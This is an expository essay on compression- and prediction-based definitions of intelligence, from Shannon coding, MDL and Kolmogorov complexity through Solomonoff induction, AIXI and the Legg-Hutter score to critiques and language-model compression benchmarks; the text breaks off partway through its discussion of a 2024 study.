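# Compression-Based Definitions of Intelligence and Where They Fail

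## Code length, prediction and the shortest program

Compression-based definitions of intelligence rate a system by how briefly it can describe its observations or, nearly equivalently, by how well it predicts them. They draw on information theory and the younger field of algorithmic information theory. Shannon (1948), in the information theory paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, studied how to reproduce a message at a distant point and how much a sender can shorten it by using its statistical structure. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently between 1964 and 1966, uses computer programs instead of statistics. It led to Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI and to the Legg-Hutter score, which rates an agent by the reward it earns across all computable environments. Critics have since shown that several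 of these definitions can give a high score to a trivial system or the best score to a wrong model of the world. Most of their objections concern technical details, such as the language in which a system writes its descriptions or the weight given to each hypothesis.

### From probabilities to bits

Suppose the results of many horse races must be sent in binary. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses a race of eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. Numbering the horses takes three bits per race. A better code gives the favourite the codeword 0, the second horse 10, the third 110, the fourth 1110, and each of the outsiders a six-bit codeword. This reduces the average to two bits per race. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends without separators.

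These lengths come from giving an outcome of probability p a codeword of −log2 p bits, which is one bit for 1/2 and six for 1/64. Short codewords are scarce because each one rules out every longer word that begins with it. Using 0 as a codeword, for example, rules out all other words that start with 0, which uses up half the supply. By Kraft's inequality, a code of this kind with given codeword lengths exists if and only if the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1. Since probabilities sum to 1, code lengths and probabilities can be converted into each other. Every distribution P yields a code with lengths −log2 P(x), up to rounding, and every code yields a distribution that gives x the probability 2^(−length).

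This is why a good predictor is a good compressor, because if it gave high probabilities to the symbols that occurred, those symbols have short codes. Most probabilities are not powers of two, so the ideal code length for a symbol is usually not a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding solves this by coding the whole sequence at once. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, splits it in proportion to the predicted probabilities of the next symbol, keeps the piece that belongs to the symbol that occurred, and repeats. The width of the last interval equals the probability that the predictor gave to the entire sequence, and a binary fraction that identifies an interval of that width needs about −log2 of the width in bits. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) puts the overhead at less than two bits for the whole message. A compressor can also be used as a predictor.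 If appending a possible next symbol to the data adds l bits to the compressed file, that symbol gets a probability proportional to 2^(−l).

The remaining definitions use the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. With a code that fits the coin, heads takes −log2 0.9 = 0.15 bits and tails takes −log2 0.1 = 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits per flip, which is the coin's *entropy*. A thousand flips therefore take about 469 bits, compared with 1,000 for a plain record. The receiver must also know the coin's bias. The observed share of heads in a thousand flips can take only 1,001 values, so specifying it takes log2 1,001, or about 10 more bits, and rounding it to a coarser grid cuts that to about half.

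If the sender instead uses a code for a fair coin, every flip takes exactly one bit, whether it lands heads or tails. That one bit is the *cross-entropy*, the average code length when outcomes come from one distribution, P, but the code fits another, Q. Its formula is −Σ P(x) log2 Q(x). The gap between cross-entropy and entropy, 0.53 bits per flip, is the *KL divergence* of Q from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P, so no code has a shorter average length than the one that fits P. Overestimating the coin's bias also lengthens the code. A sender who assumes 99% heads uses 0.68 bits per flip on average, because each tail now needs 6.64. A sender who has the bias backwards, at 10% heads, uses 3.0, three times the length of the plain record. If a model gives tails zero probability, the first tail has an infinite code length.

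Most data have no short description under any given code, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. Grünwald calculates in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the chance of compressing a run of fair coin flips by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. Compression is also meaningful only if the code is fixed before the data arrive, because anyone who already knows the data can write a code that gives them the codeword 1.

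### Paying for the model as well as the data

Usually nobody knows the right model in advance, and a richer model will always fit the data at hand at least as well. Through any n points (with distinct x-values) there runs a polynomial of degree n − 1 that hits every one of them, noise included, and it tends to predict new points from the same source very badly. Jorma Rissanen's *minimum description length* principle, which dates from 1978, deals with this by charging for the model too. In its two-part form the rule is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

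L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) = −log2 P(D|H) is the number that describe the data D with its help.

We can compare four candidate models on 1,000 flips of the coin above, 900 of them heads. Each adjustable parameter takes 10 bits to describe, as before, and we leave out the few bits that name the type of model.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the flips | Total |
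|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coin with a fixed bias | 10 | 469 | 479 |
| Coin whose bias depends on the previous flip | 20 | about 468 | about 488 |
| A list of all 1,000 results | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The list fits perfectly but saves nothing, because the bits it removes from the encoded data are added to the description of the model. It also doesn't help predict flip 1,001. The third model fits better than the second because neighbouring flips nearly always show some chance correlation. But describing that correlation takes ten bits and shortens the encoded data by only about one.

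The weak point of the method is L(H). The data have a natural code, with lengths −log2 P(D|H), but hypotheses do not, and a hypothesis that is long in one code may be short in another. Grünwald explains that, for a wide range of model families, if one of the models generated the data, two-part MDL will select it under almost any fixed code once the sample is large enough. The code must stay the same as the sample grows. If the code at each sample size had codewords only for models that memorise a whole sample of that size, two-part MDL would always choose a memorising model. With small samples, the choice of code can decide the result. Rissanen's later "refined" version avoids this problem in many standard cases by giving each family of models a single code for the data, with a penalty for how many distinguishable patterns the family can fit.

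Grünwald treats MDL's preference for short models as a strategy for limited data, which does not require the world to be simple. His example uses noisy measurements of an exponential curve, which is not a polynomial of any degree. If the candidate models are all polynomials, MDL selects a low degree at first and higher degrees as the measurements accumulate, and the fitted curve converges on the exponential.

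How much a method can compress depends on the patterns its models can express. Grünwald's tutorial opens with a string of 10,000 bits, 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A model that treats the string as tosses of a biased coin, with 25% ones, needs about 8,100 bits to encode it. A model that predicts each bit from the previous three makes no errors and needs a little over 100 bits in total. But that model would not help with the digits of π, which look like uniform noise to any model that counts frequencies. Bédard estimates that encoding the first ten billion digits at four bits each would take forty billion bits, although a one-line formula can generate them.

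### The shortest program

The next step is to allow every pattern that a computer can generate. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts on a chosen universal computer, the *reference machine*. No string has a complexity much above its own length, since a program can always contain the string and print it. By the counting argument, most strings have no program much shorter than that. The repeated 0001 and the digits of π have far shorter programs. K(x) is defined for an individual string, without a probability distribution.

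The drawback is that no program can compute K. The proof is a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase of nineteen syllables. If a program could compute K, another program could use it to go through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a limit B. This second program would consist of a fixed part plus about 2 log2 B bits for writing down B. If the fixed part takes 1,000 bits and B is 2,000, the whole program comes to about 1,023 bits. But by construction, the number it prints has no program of 2,000 bits or fewer, which is a contradiction, so no program can compute K.

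Legg (2008) notes in *Machine Super Intelligence* that one can approach K from above, by running all programs side by side and keeping the shortest that has so far printed x and halted. The estimate can only fall, but nobody can tell in general when it has stopped falling, because a shorter program that is still running might later print x and halt. Ordinary compression software gives a cruder estimate of the same kind.

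K also depends on the reference machine, and here the *invariance theorem* limits the damage. Suppose one machine runs Python and the other LISP. Any LISP program will run on the Python machine if one puts a LISP interpreter, written in Python, in front of it. The shortest Python description of x is therefore at most one interpreter longer than the shortest LISP description, and the same holds in reverse. For any two such languages A and B there is a constant c such that

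|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The theorem holds only for machines that can take the added program without lengthening the rest of the input. Bédard mentions a universal machine that reads its programs in unary notation, to which the theorem does not apply. The constant does not grow with x, so theorists often drop the reference machine from the notation, but the constant can be large. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, a change of language changes the complexity of a ten-million-bit string by at most 1% of the string's length, but for a thousand-bit string the bound is too loose to be informative. Grünwald gives the potential size of the constant and the uncomputability of K as the two reasons why the ideal form of MDL, with all programs as hypotheses, is not a practical method.

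### Prediction with all programs at once

Solomonoff's interest was in prediction, and instead of keeping only the shortest program he kept them all. Bédard describes the idea as a monkey in front of a computer. Flip a fair coin for every bit of the program, and ask how probable it is that the output begins with x. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so the answer is

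M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

This is Solomonoff's *universal prior*. The sum converges only if programs mark their own end, so that no complete program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then keeps the total below 1. Solomonoff's first version lacked this requirement, so its sum was infinite. Leonid Levin and Chaitin added the requirement in the 1970s, and K is usually defined using these self-delimiting programs.

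Each additional bit in a program halves its weight, so short programs dominate and M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), or a normalised version of it. After many repetitions of 0001, programs that continue the pattern have most of the weight. A program that breaks the pattern at the 741st symbol fits the first 740 equally well, but it has to contain the number 741 and an instruction to do something different there, and those extra bits remove most of its weight.

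The prior has a second form, equal to the first up to a constant factor. List all computable probability distributions ν (strictly, a somewhat larger class), give each the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν, and add up the weighted predictions. If the data come from a distribution μ on the list, then μ is one of the terms in the sum, and the sum cannot be smaller than the term:

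M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

Taking −log2 of both sides shows that a code built on M is at most K(μ) bits longer than the code that fits the true source, however long the data. For the 90% coin, the same limit applies to a thousand flips and to a billion.

An error bound follows. The expected excess code length, summed over all steps, is a total KL divergence, and at each step the squared difference between two predicted probabilities is at most half their KL divergence when one measures that in natural logarithms. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978, as Legg states it, is that the expected squared differences between the universal prediction and the true probability, added up over an infinite sequence, come to no more than

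(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

If μ takes 1,000 bits to specify, the total is at most 347. We should then expect the prediction to be off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 34,700 of the infinitely many steps.

In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter points out that Solomonoff's bound on squared differences would still allow the universal predictor to make infinitely many errors where a predictor that knows μ makes finitely many. He rules this out by proving that if the informed predictor expects E errors and H is the total KL divergence, the universal predictor expects fewer than E + H + √(2EH). On a deterministic computable sequence E is zero, so the universal predictor makes a finite number of errors, at most about 0.69 · K(μ) plus a constant.

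All of this requires the data to come from a computable source. The source may be random, as the coin is, but some program must be able to calculate its probabilities. The bound does not cover the sequence that records, program by program, which programs eventually halt, because no program generates it. The guarantee also holds only in expectation, so results can be worse on an unlucky sequence. M itself is uncomputable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) calls the prior "semi-computable", meaning that there are algorithms that get closer to its value at every step.

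The bound depends on the reference machine through K(μ), but changing the machine changes K(μ) by at most the invariance constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that compression and prediction work for any choice of machine in this sense, but prove that no such theorem is possible for AIXI. Even for prediction, the guarantee is only long-run. If the shortest program for μ on a given machine is longer than m bits, the bound does not rule out an error at each of the first m steps.

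### Agents that act on what they observe

In Solomonoff's setting, the predictions have no effect on the data. Legg's examples are the movement of the planets and, for an investor too poor to influence it, the stock market. But in chess, the opponent's next move depends on the player's last one, and good predictions are useful only so far as they lead to good moves.

The standard framework for this case is a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step t, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment returns an *observation* and a *reward*, which is by convention a number between 0 and 1. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing the next action given the history. The environment μ gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. Together, π and μ determine the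 probability of any history, and the *value* of π in μ is the expected sum of rewards, with each step's reward weighted by a discount.

Legg illustrates the loop with a betting game. The player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the policy "always guess one" earns 50 cents a round on average and "always guess two" earns 25. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, "always guess two" earns 81 cents and "always guess one" earns 18. A policy that counts the heads and then settles on a guess will do nearly as well as the better of these two policies in either game, after some losses at the start.

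Whether early losses matter depends on how heavily later rewards are discounted. Legg compares an agent that collects 0.5 at every step with one that averages 0.1 for 90 steps while it searches for something better, then collects 1 at every step. The first agent is ahead by 50 to 19 after 100 steps, but behind by 500 to 919 after 1,000. If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the second agent has the higher value only when that fraction is above roughly 0.991.

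In the coin game, a bad guess loses only one round, and the player sees how the coins fell whatever the guess was. In other environments, a single mistake can be permanent. Legg describes an example, taken from Hutter, with two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful reward forever and the other to none, and the agent can't go back. A second environment is identical except that the doors are swapped. An agent that hasn't been told which environment it is in must choose a door before it has any observations to learn from, and the right door in one environment leads to no reward in the other. So no single policy, however well it predicts, can do as well in both environments as an agent that knows which one it is in.

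## How compression became a definition of intelligence

Writers often conflate three claims that connect compression with intelligence, though an argument for one need not support the other two. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) makes the most direct claim, that compressing well amounts to being intelligent. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to reach goals in many environments, and uses description length only to decide how much each environment counts. Jürgen Schmidhuber describes intelligence as a drive to compress better, in which an agent is rewarded for compression progress, the number of bits by which it shortens its description of its data after learning something.

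### Compression as a test

Mahoney starts from the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. What people say and write follows some probability distribution P, although nobody can write it down. "Recognize speech", for example, is more probable than "reckon eyes peach", which sounds nearly the same. Suppose a machine could compute P(s) for every string of text s. Given a conversation q that ends in a question, it could work out the probability of each possible answer a as

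P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q)

and draw its reply from that distribution. The judge would get the same spread of answers from the machine as from the human, and could not tell them apart. A text compressor needs this same P to set its code lengths, so Mahoney concludes that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing Turing's test.

People pass the test but are very bad at compressing text, which looks like a counterexample. Mahoney replies that people easily do the difficult part, which is knowing that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". They fail only because the compressor and the decompressor must calculate exactly the same probabilities, which two computers can do but two brains, or one brain on two different days, cannot.

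The argument depends on a perfect model of P, though, and it is much less clear what a nearly perfect one could do. Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated from the results that written English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney puts the figure at about 1. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who argues that a model which can predict how a detective story turns out must have grasped its facts, lies and motives. But a novel of 500,000 characters takes about 500,000 bits at Mahoney's rate, and working out which of eight equally likely suspects is guilty saves three bits. Most of a compressor's gains come from spelling, grammar and common phrases.

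Mahoney's essay also gives the reasons for the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress Wikipedia text that Hutter funds. It began in 2006 with 100 megabytes of text and now uses one gigabyte. An entry's size is the combined size of the compressing program and a self-extracting archive. If the unpacking program did not count, a contestant could put the whole text in it and submit an empty archive. The prize pays €500,000 × (L − S)/L for reducing the record from L bytes to S, if the improvement is at least 1%, and allows 30 days of public comment before each award. Programs may use up to 10 gigabytes of memory and run for up to about 50 hours.

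The latest award listed in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* went to Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll on 3 September 2024. They received €7,950 for an entry of 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original file's size. In *fx2-cmix*, they report that the compressing program accounts for only 441,463 of those bytes. The next winner has to get below 109,685,197 bytes. The best result in July 2019, before the prize moved to this file, was 116,673,681 bytes, so five years of work reduced the size by only 5%. Later submissions such as *cmix-obias* build on the same program.

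The record works out at 0.89 bits per character, which is below Mahoney's estimate for English, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Wikipedia's files contain a lot of markup that compresses easily. The rules allow a winning program to fail on every input except this one file. Legg and Hutter doubt that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI. They also point out that a young child knows a good deal about getting around in the world, but that this knowledge would hardly help to compress an encyclopedia.

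José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from the late 1990s, replaces the large file with short puzzles of known complexity. In one item, of complexity 9, the task is to find the letter that follows a, d, g, j, which is m. In another, of complexity 12, it is to find the letter that follows a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because a sequence that runs backwards through the alphabet alternates with one that moves forward two letters at a time. Since K is uncomputable, Hernández-Orallo uses a variant by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Programs that run for very long then cannot have the lowest total, so a search for the simplest explanation can stop. Each item has one explanation that is much simpler than any rival, so the right answer is clear and depends less on the choice of reference machine.

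Hernández-Orallo has tried the C-test on people, with results that Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable. They mainly object that the test is passive, since the candidate's answers don't affect the next question, and success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". They also warn that a machine could use a collection of special-purpose algorithms to get a respectable score on an ordinary IQ test and be nearly useless at anything else. A program written for letter sequences could do the same on the C-test.

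### Goals weighted by simplicity

Legg and Hutter's own definition is about acting. Informally, intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact they take the loop of actions, observations and rewards and change one detail. Instead of discounting later rewards, they admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1 over the entire future. An agent with policy π then has the score

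Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

E is the set of all computable environments, including random ones, whose rewards stay within the limit. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) are those of Solomonoff's universal prior, applied here to environments, and they depend on the reference machine.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. This preference can lead to a worse result. In one of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?". A player who says yes gets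 the note, until the 13th round, when a player who says yes gets shot. A dim player who has missed the pattern might say no and survive. The score handles such cases by averaging over environments, since one in which yes wins the note every time has a shorter description and therefore a larger weight.

An environment's complexity determines only its weight, and its rewards determine the goal. The programs for an environment that rewards winning at chess and one that rewards losing differ by a few bits, so the two have similar weights, but a policy that does well in one does badly in the other.

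The following example has three environments, each with a left and a right button. A correct press in round k earns a reward of 2^(−k), so the total reward cannot exceed 1. The program lengths are invented. One agent always presses left. The other, the switcher, starts with left, repeats any press that earns a reward, and changes buttons after any press that doesn't.

| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | Reward, always left | Reward, switcher |
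|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Right pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Changing buttons pays | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.125 | 0.198 |

In the environment that rewards pressing right, the switcher misses the first round's reward of 1/2 and collects every reward after that. In the environment that rewards changing, it earns 1/4 in round 2, nothing in round 3 because it doesn't change, 1/16 in round 4, and so on, for a total of 1/3. A perfect policy for that environment alone would earn 1/2 there, but matching it would raise the switcher's overall score by only 0.005. The switcher's one wrong press in the environment that rewards pressing right lowers its score by twelve times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect a very low score for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because it excels in one fairly complex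 environment but fails in very simple ones.

AIXI is the policy with the highest possible score. At each step, it weights each environment μ consistent with the history by 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ assigned to the observations and rewards so far. It then works through all possible continuations and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing the same way.

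With only the three environments above, AIXI can start with either button. If it presses left and gets nothing, two candidates remain, "right pays" and "changing buttons pays", and their weights favor the first by four to one. Pressing right pays in both, so round 2 does not distinguish them. In round 3 it presses right again, because the odds are still four to one. If that fails, only "changing buttons pays" is left, and AIXI alternates from then on. Its score is 0.199, slightly above the switcher's. The real AIXI has to do this for all computable environments, which makes it uncomputable.

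Description length determines the weights of the environments and, in AIXI's case, shapes the agent's beliefs, but the score doesn't measure how briefly the agent describes anything. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would therefore score as well as a compact program with the same behaviour, because they care about how well the agent performs. Others want compression inside the agent. David Dowe, for instance, proposed extending Turing's test by requiring a compressed representation of the subject matter, which would rule out such tables.

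### From predicting well to acting well

Mahoney cites Hutter's theory as proof that compression is equivalent to general intelligence. In Mahoney's summary, the optimal agent guesses that the shortest program consistent with its observations controls the environment. This simplifies AIXI, which weighs all the consistent programs. More importantly, an agent can guess correctly how its environment works without acting on that guess. For example, it could know which of two buttons gives a reward and press neither.

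*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives an everyday example in which two people predict rain but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence is predictive ability, the two are equally intelligent, and a weather forecasting system is intelligent too.

A defender of the predictive view could reply that very little is missing. If the data include the rewards, a good enough predictor can forecast the reward from each action, and one more line of code ("take the action with the highest forecast reward") turns it into an agent. I think this is right about AIXI, which has unlimited computing time and receives its rewards from outside.

 

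When time is limited, choosing an action can be harder than predicting its result. A short program containing the rules of chess predicts the board after any legal move without error, but finding a good move takes an enormous search. The agent must also predict the results of actions it has never tried.

The reply also takes the rewards as given, and code length does not measure which outcomes are worth bringing about. If a house burns down on one day in a thousand, a forecaster who knows the rate but not the day needs about 11 bits to record the thousand days, so foreseeing the fire would save at most that many. Learning that a coin lands heads 90% of the time saves about 531 bits over a thousand flips, nearly fifty times as much, even if the flips have no consequences.

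Even the starting premise that an ideal agent must predict well needs qualification. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that predicts nothing is optimal there. An ideal agent has to predict only what affects its rewards, whereas a compressor has to encode all of its data.

Chen instead defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. The benefit has to result from the prediction, so someone who benefits by luck doesn't qualify. This resolves the umbrella example but again raises the question of what counts as a benefit. Legg and Hutter answer it by including a reward in each environment.

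### When the shortest solution leaves too much out

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raises a different problem, which is that the shortest solution to past tasks may lack what future tasks need. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, accounting for its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new situations differ from the old ones. The ARC Prize, a competition based on Chollet's puzzles, still uses this definition. Its organisers argue that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge would let developers "buy" skill, which would hide how well a system generalises.

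Chollet expresses the difference between old and new situations as *generalisation difficulty*. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible in the training situations, and S the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the new ones. The difficulty is

K(S|T) / K(S),

where K(S|T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it receives T as input. The ratio is close to 0 if T already contains nearly everything that S needs, and close to 1 if T is no help.

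Suppose a van has only ever driven from its depot to one bakery. The shortest program for that job is a list of turns, perhaps 20 bits long. If roadworks close a street, the driver needs a map and a method for finding routes, which might take 2,000 bits. The list of turns can supply at most about 20 of those bits, so the generalisation difficulty is about 0.99. A driver who had noted the side streets would cope better, but the shortest solution to the old task leaves them out.

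How much this weakens compression as a definition depends on what the system compresses. The list of turns compresses only a solution, whereas a lossless compression of everything the driver saw would have to include the side streets. Solomonoff's predictor also keeps the longer programs that fit the data, so it does not rely only on the shortest one. With more varied experience, the map also becomes the shorter option, since at 20 bits per list, the lists for more than a hundred destinations take up more space than the map. These points don't apply to streets that the driver has never seen.

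The textbook Deep Learning with Python makes a related complaint about neural networks whose parameters stay fixed after training, calling such a model "backward-looking". This objection does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor, which revises its weights after every symbol.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees with Chollet that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chen objects that a learner's efficiency varies a great deal between stages of learning, which makes it hard to say which of two learners is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's score already partly reflects learning speed, since rewards missed while learning lower the total, as they did for the switcher, but it makes no deduction for what the designers built in.

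### Is compression understanding?

Philosophers have argued over a related claim, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin put as "comprehension is compression". Daniel Wilkenfeld brought the idea into the philosophy of understanding in 2018, and Queloz and Beckmann defend a weaker version of it. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws, which greatly compressed the data and advanced understanding. But a stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, without learning anything about the planets.

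Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts depend on each other. They call compression the "shadow" of such a model, because the model makes the data predictable and predictable data need less storage. The stenographer also found patterns, but they were in Brahe's notation, so they don't help predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann treat a program that makes .zip files the same way. It detects repeated strings and frequent symbols, which amounts to a modest grasp of the text's surface but not of its subject. The size of the compressed file alone doesn't show which kind of pattern the compressor found.

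Compressing a vocabulary can make reasoning harder. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" with a single connective, the Sheffer stroke ↑, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". But "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements soon become unreadable. People keep the extra symbols because they save more bits in the statements than they add to the vocabulary.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that human theories are extremely brief partly for social reasons. People need to show others that they understand something, and to teach it, and three laws are easier to pass on than a large table of numbers. A system that only has to predict accurately may end up with a large model that nobody can read. They call this opaque understanding and count many deep learning systems and large climate models as examples. If they are right, a short model is a sign of understanding in people,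 but understanding in general does not require one.

In *AGI as Second Being*, Wang and Ji (2025) reject the whole approach. They argue that if any sufficiently complex functional system counts as intelligent, then so do vast databases and lookup tables. Legg and Hutter concede the point about tables, and the argument works against definitions based only on behaviour. It fails against compression because a table of all the data, like the list of coin flips, saves no bits.

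Wang and Ji's more serious charge is that prediction and compression presuppose the concepts they use. A predictor relies on grammatical rules, causal frameworks or a division of the world into objects and properties, and Wang and Ji ask where these came from. They count Kepler's ellipses and Newton's gravitation as new structures that no refinement of the old predictions would have produced. Queloz and Beckmann use Kepler and Newton as their model case of compression. Both sides can agree that Kepler's laws shorten the data while disagreeing about whether that explains his achievement. Wang and Ji have a point, since code length can rank the ellipse above the older circles only after someone has thought to try an ellipse.

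Solomonoff's predictor avoids most of the difficulty by including every computable concept from the start. It still requires a programming language and a fixed set of symbols for its observations, and no computer can run it. Practical compressors search a much smaller set of models chosen by their designers.

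## What compression measurements of language models show

Large language models are the most studied practical compressors. Such a model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Developers train it by adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. They minimise the cross-entropy, or average code length, so training a language model means training a compressor, even if nobody uses it to compress files.

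### From probabilities to a file

Arithmetic coding turns a model's predictions into compressed bits. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate it with the word AIXI, using an alphabet of A, I and X. The model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, and the interval narrows to 0.09–0.36. The last two letters narrow it further, and seven bits, 0101010, are enough to identify the final interval. These bits equal about 0.328 as a binary fraction. The decoder runs the same model and reverses the steps. Since 0.328 lies between 0 and 0.45, the first letter is A, and since it lies between 0.09 and 0.36, the second is I.

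Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla can only process a short stretch of data at a time, so they split the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece separately. The table gives compressed sizes as a percentage of the original. The first four rows are standard compression programs, which ran on the whole file.

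| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

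(The paper's abstract has 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla on images and speech. On either set of figures it beats PNG and FLAC.)

The text result is the least surprising, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and recall may partly explain the 8.3%. Chinchilla's developers trained it on websites, books and code, and its parameters stay fixed while it compresses, so it must pick up an image's patterns from the earlier bytes of the same piece. The small model, which Delétang and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text alone, more than doubles the size of images and speech.

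"Language Modeling Is Compression" also used the compressors to generate data. Given the left half of each row of an image, Chinchilla continued it plausibly for a while, but its errors accumulated and the finished picture was incoherent. A good compression rate means that a model predicts the next step well when given the true data up to that point, but it does not guarantee a good long continuation.

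### Counting the parameters

The last column of the table includes the size of the model, which changes the ranking completely. A receiver can't decode anything without Chinchilla, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the file being compressed is only one gigabyte. The model's size is the L(H) term in two-part MDL, and it has to count for the same reason that the decompression program counts in the Hutter Prize.

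Counting a model's parameters toward the compressed size matters less as the data grow. Chinchilla saves 14.7% of the text's original size compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text before the saving equaled the size of its parameters. Smaller models are better for smaller amounts of data. Delétang and colleagues found that, for each of their text files, adding parameters beyond a certain model size increased the combined size of the model and the compressed data. The Hutter Prize record for the same gigabyte of Wikipedia is 11.1% of the original size, including the program.

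*Prequential coding* is another way to include the model in the compressed size. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and train it on the text as they encode and decode it. After decoding a page, the receiver performs the same training step on it as the sender did, so the sender never has to transmit the parameters. The compressed size includes only the training script and the encoded text, which takes more bits at the start, when the network has learned little. Slow learning therefore increases the compressed size, but a large number of parameters does not by itself. Delétang and colleagues note that this method gives better compression rates for large networks, but both sides have to do the whole training, which required too much computation for their models.

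Leaving the model out of the count is legitimate if one states what the result is relative to. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a language model's code length as an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, provided that both sides share a protocol that includes the model, tokeniser and coder, which makes them part of the reference machine. The bound holds up to a constant, but if the reference machine is an ordinary computer, that constant would have to cover the model itself, which for Chinchilla is 140 gigabytes, or 1.1 trillion bits.

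### Code length and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models that compress text better also do better on other tasks. They compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. They measured compression in *bits per character*, because models divide text into tokens differently, and did not add the size of the parameters to the compressed size. To keep the models from reciting memorized text, they chose the newest text they could get, from the summer and autumn of 2023. They used about 131 million characters of web pages for knowledge, 98 million of program code for programming, and 101 million of mathematics papers for mathematics. All models could use the same amount of preceding text.

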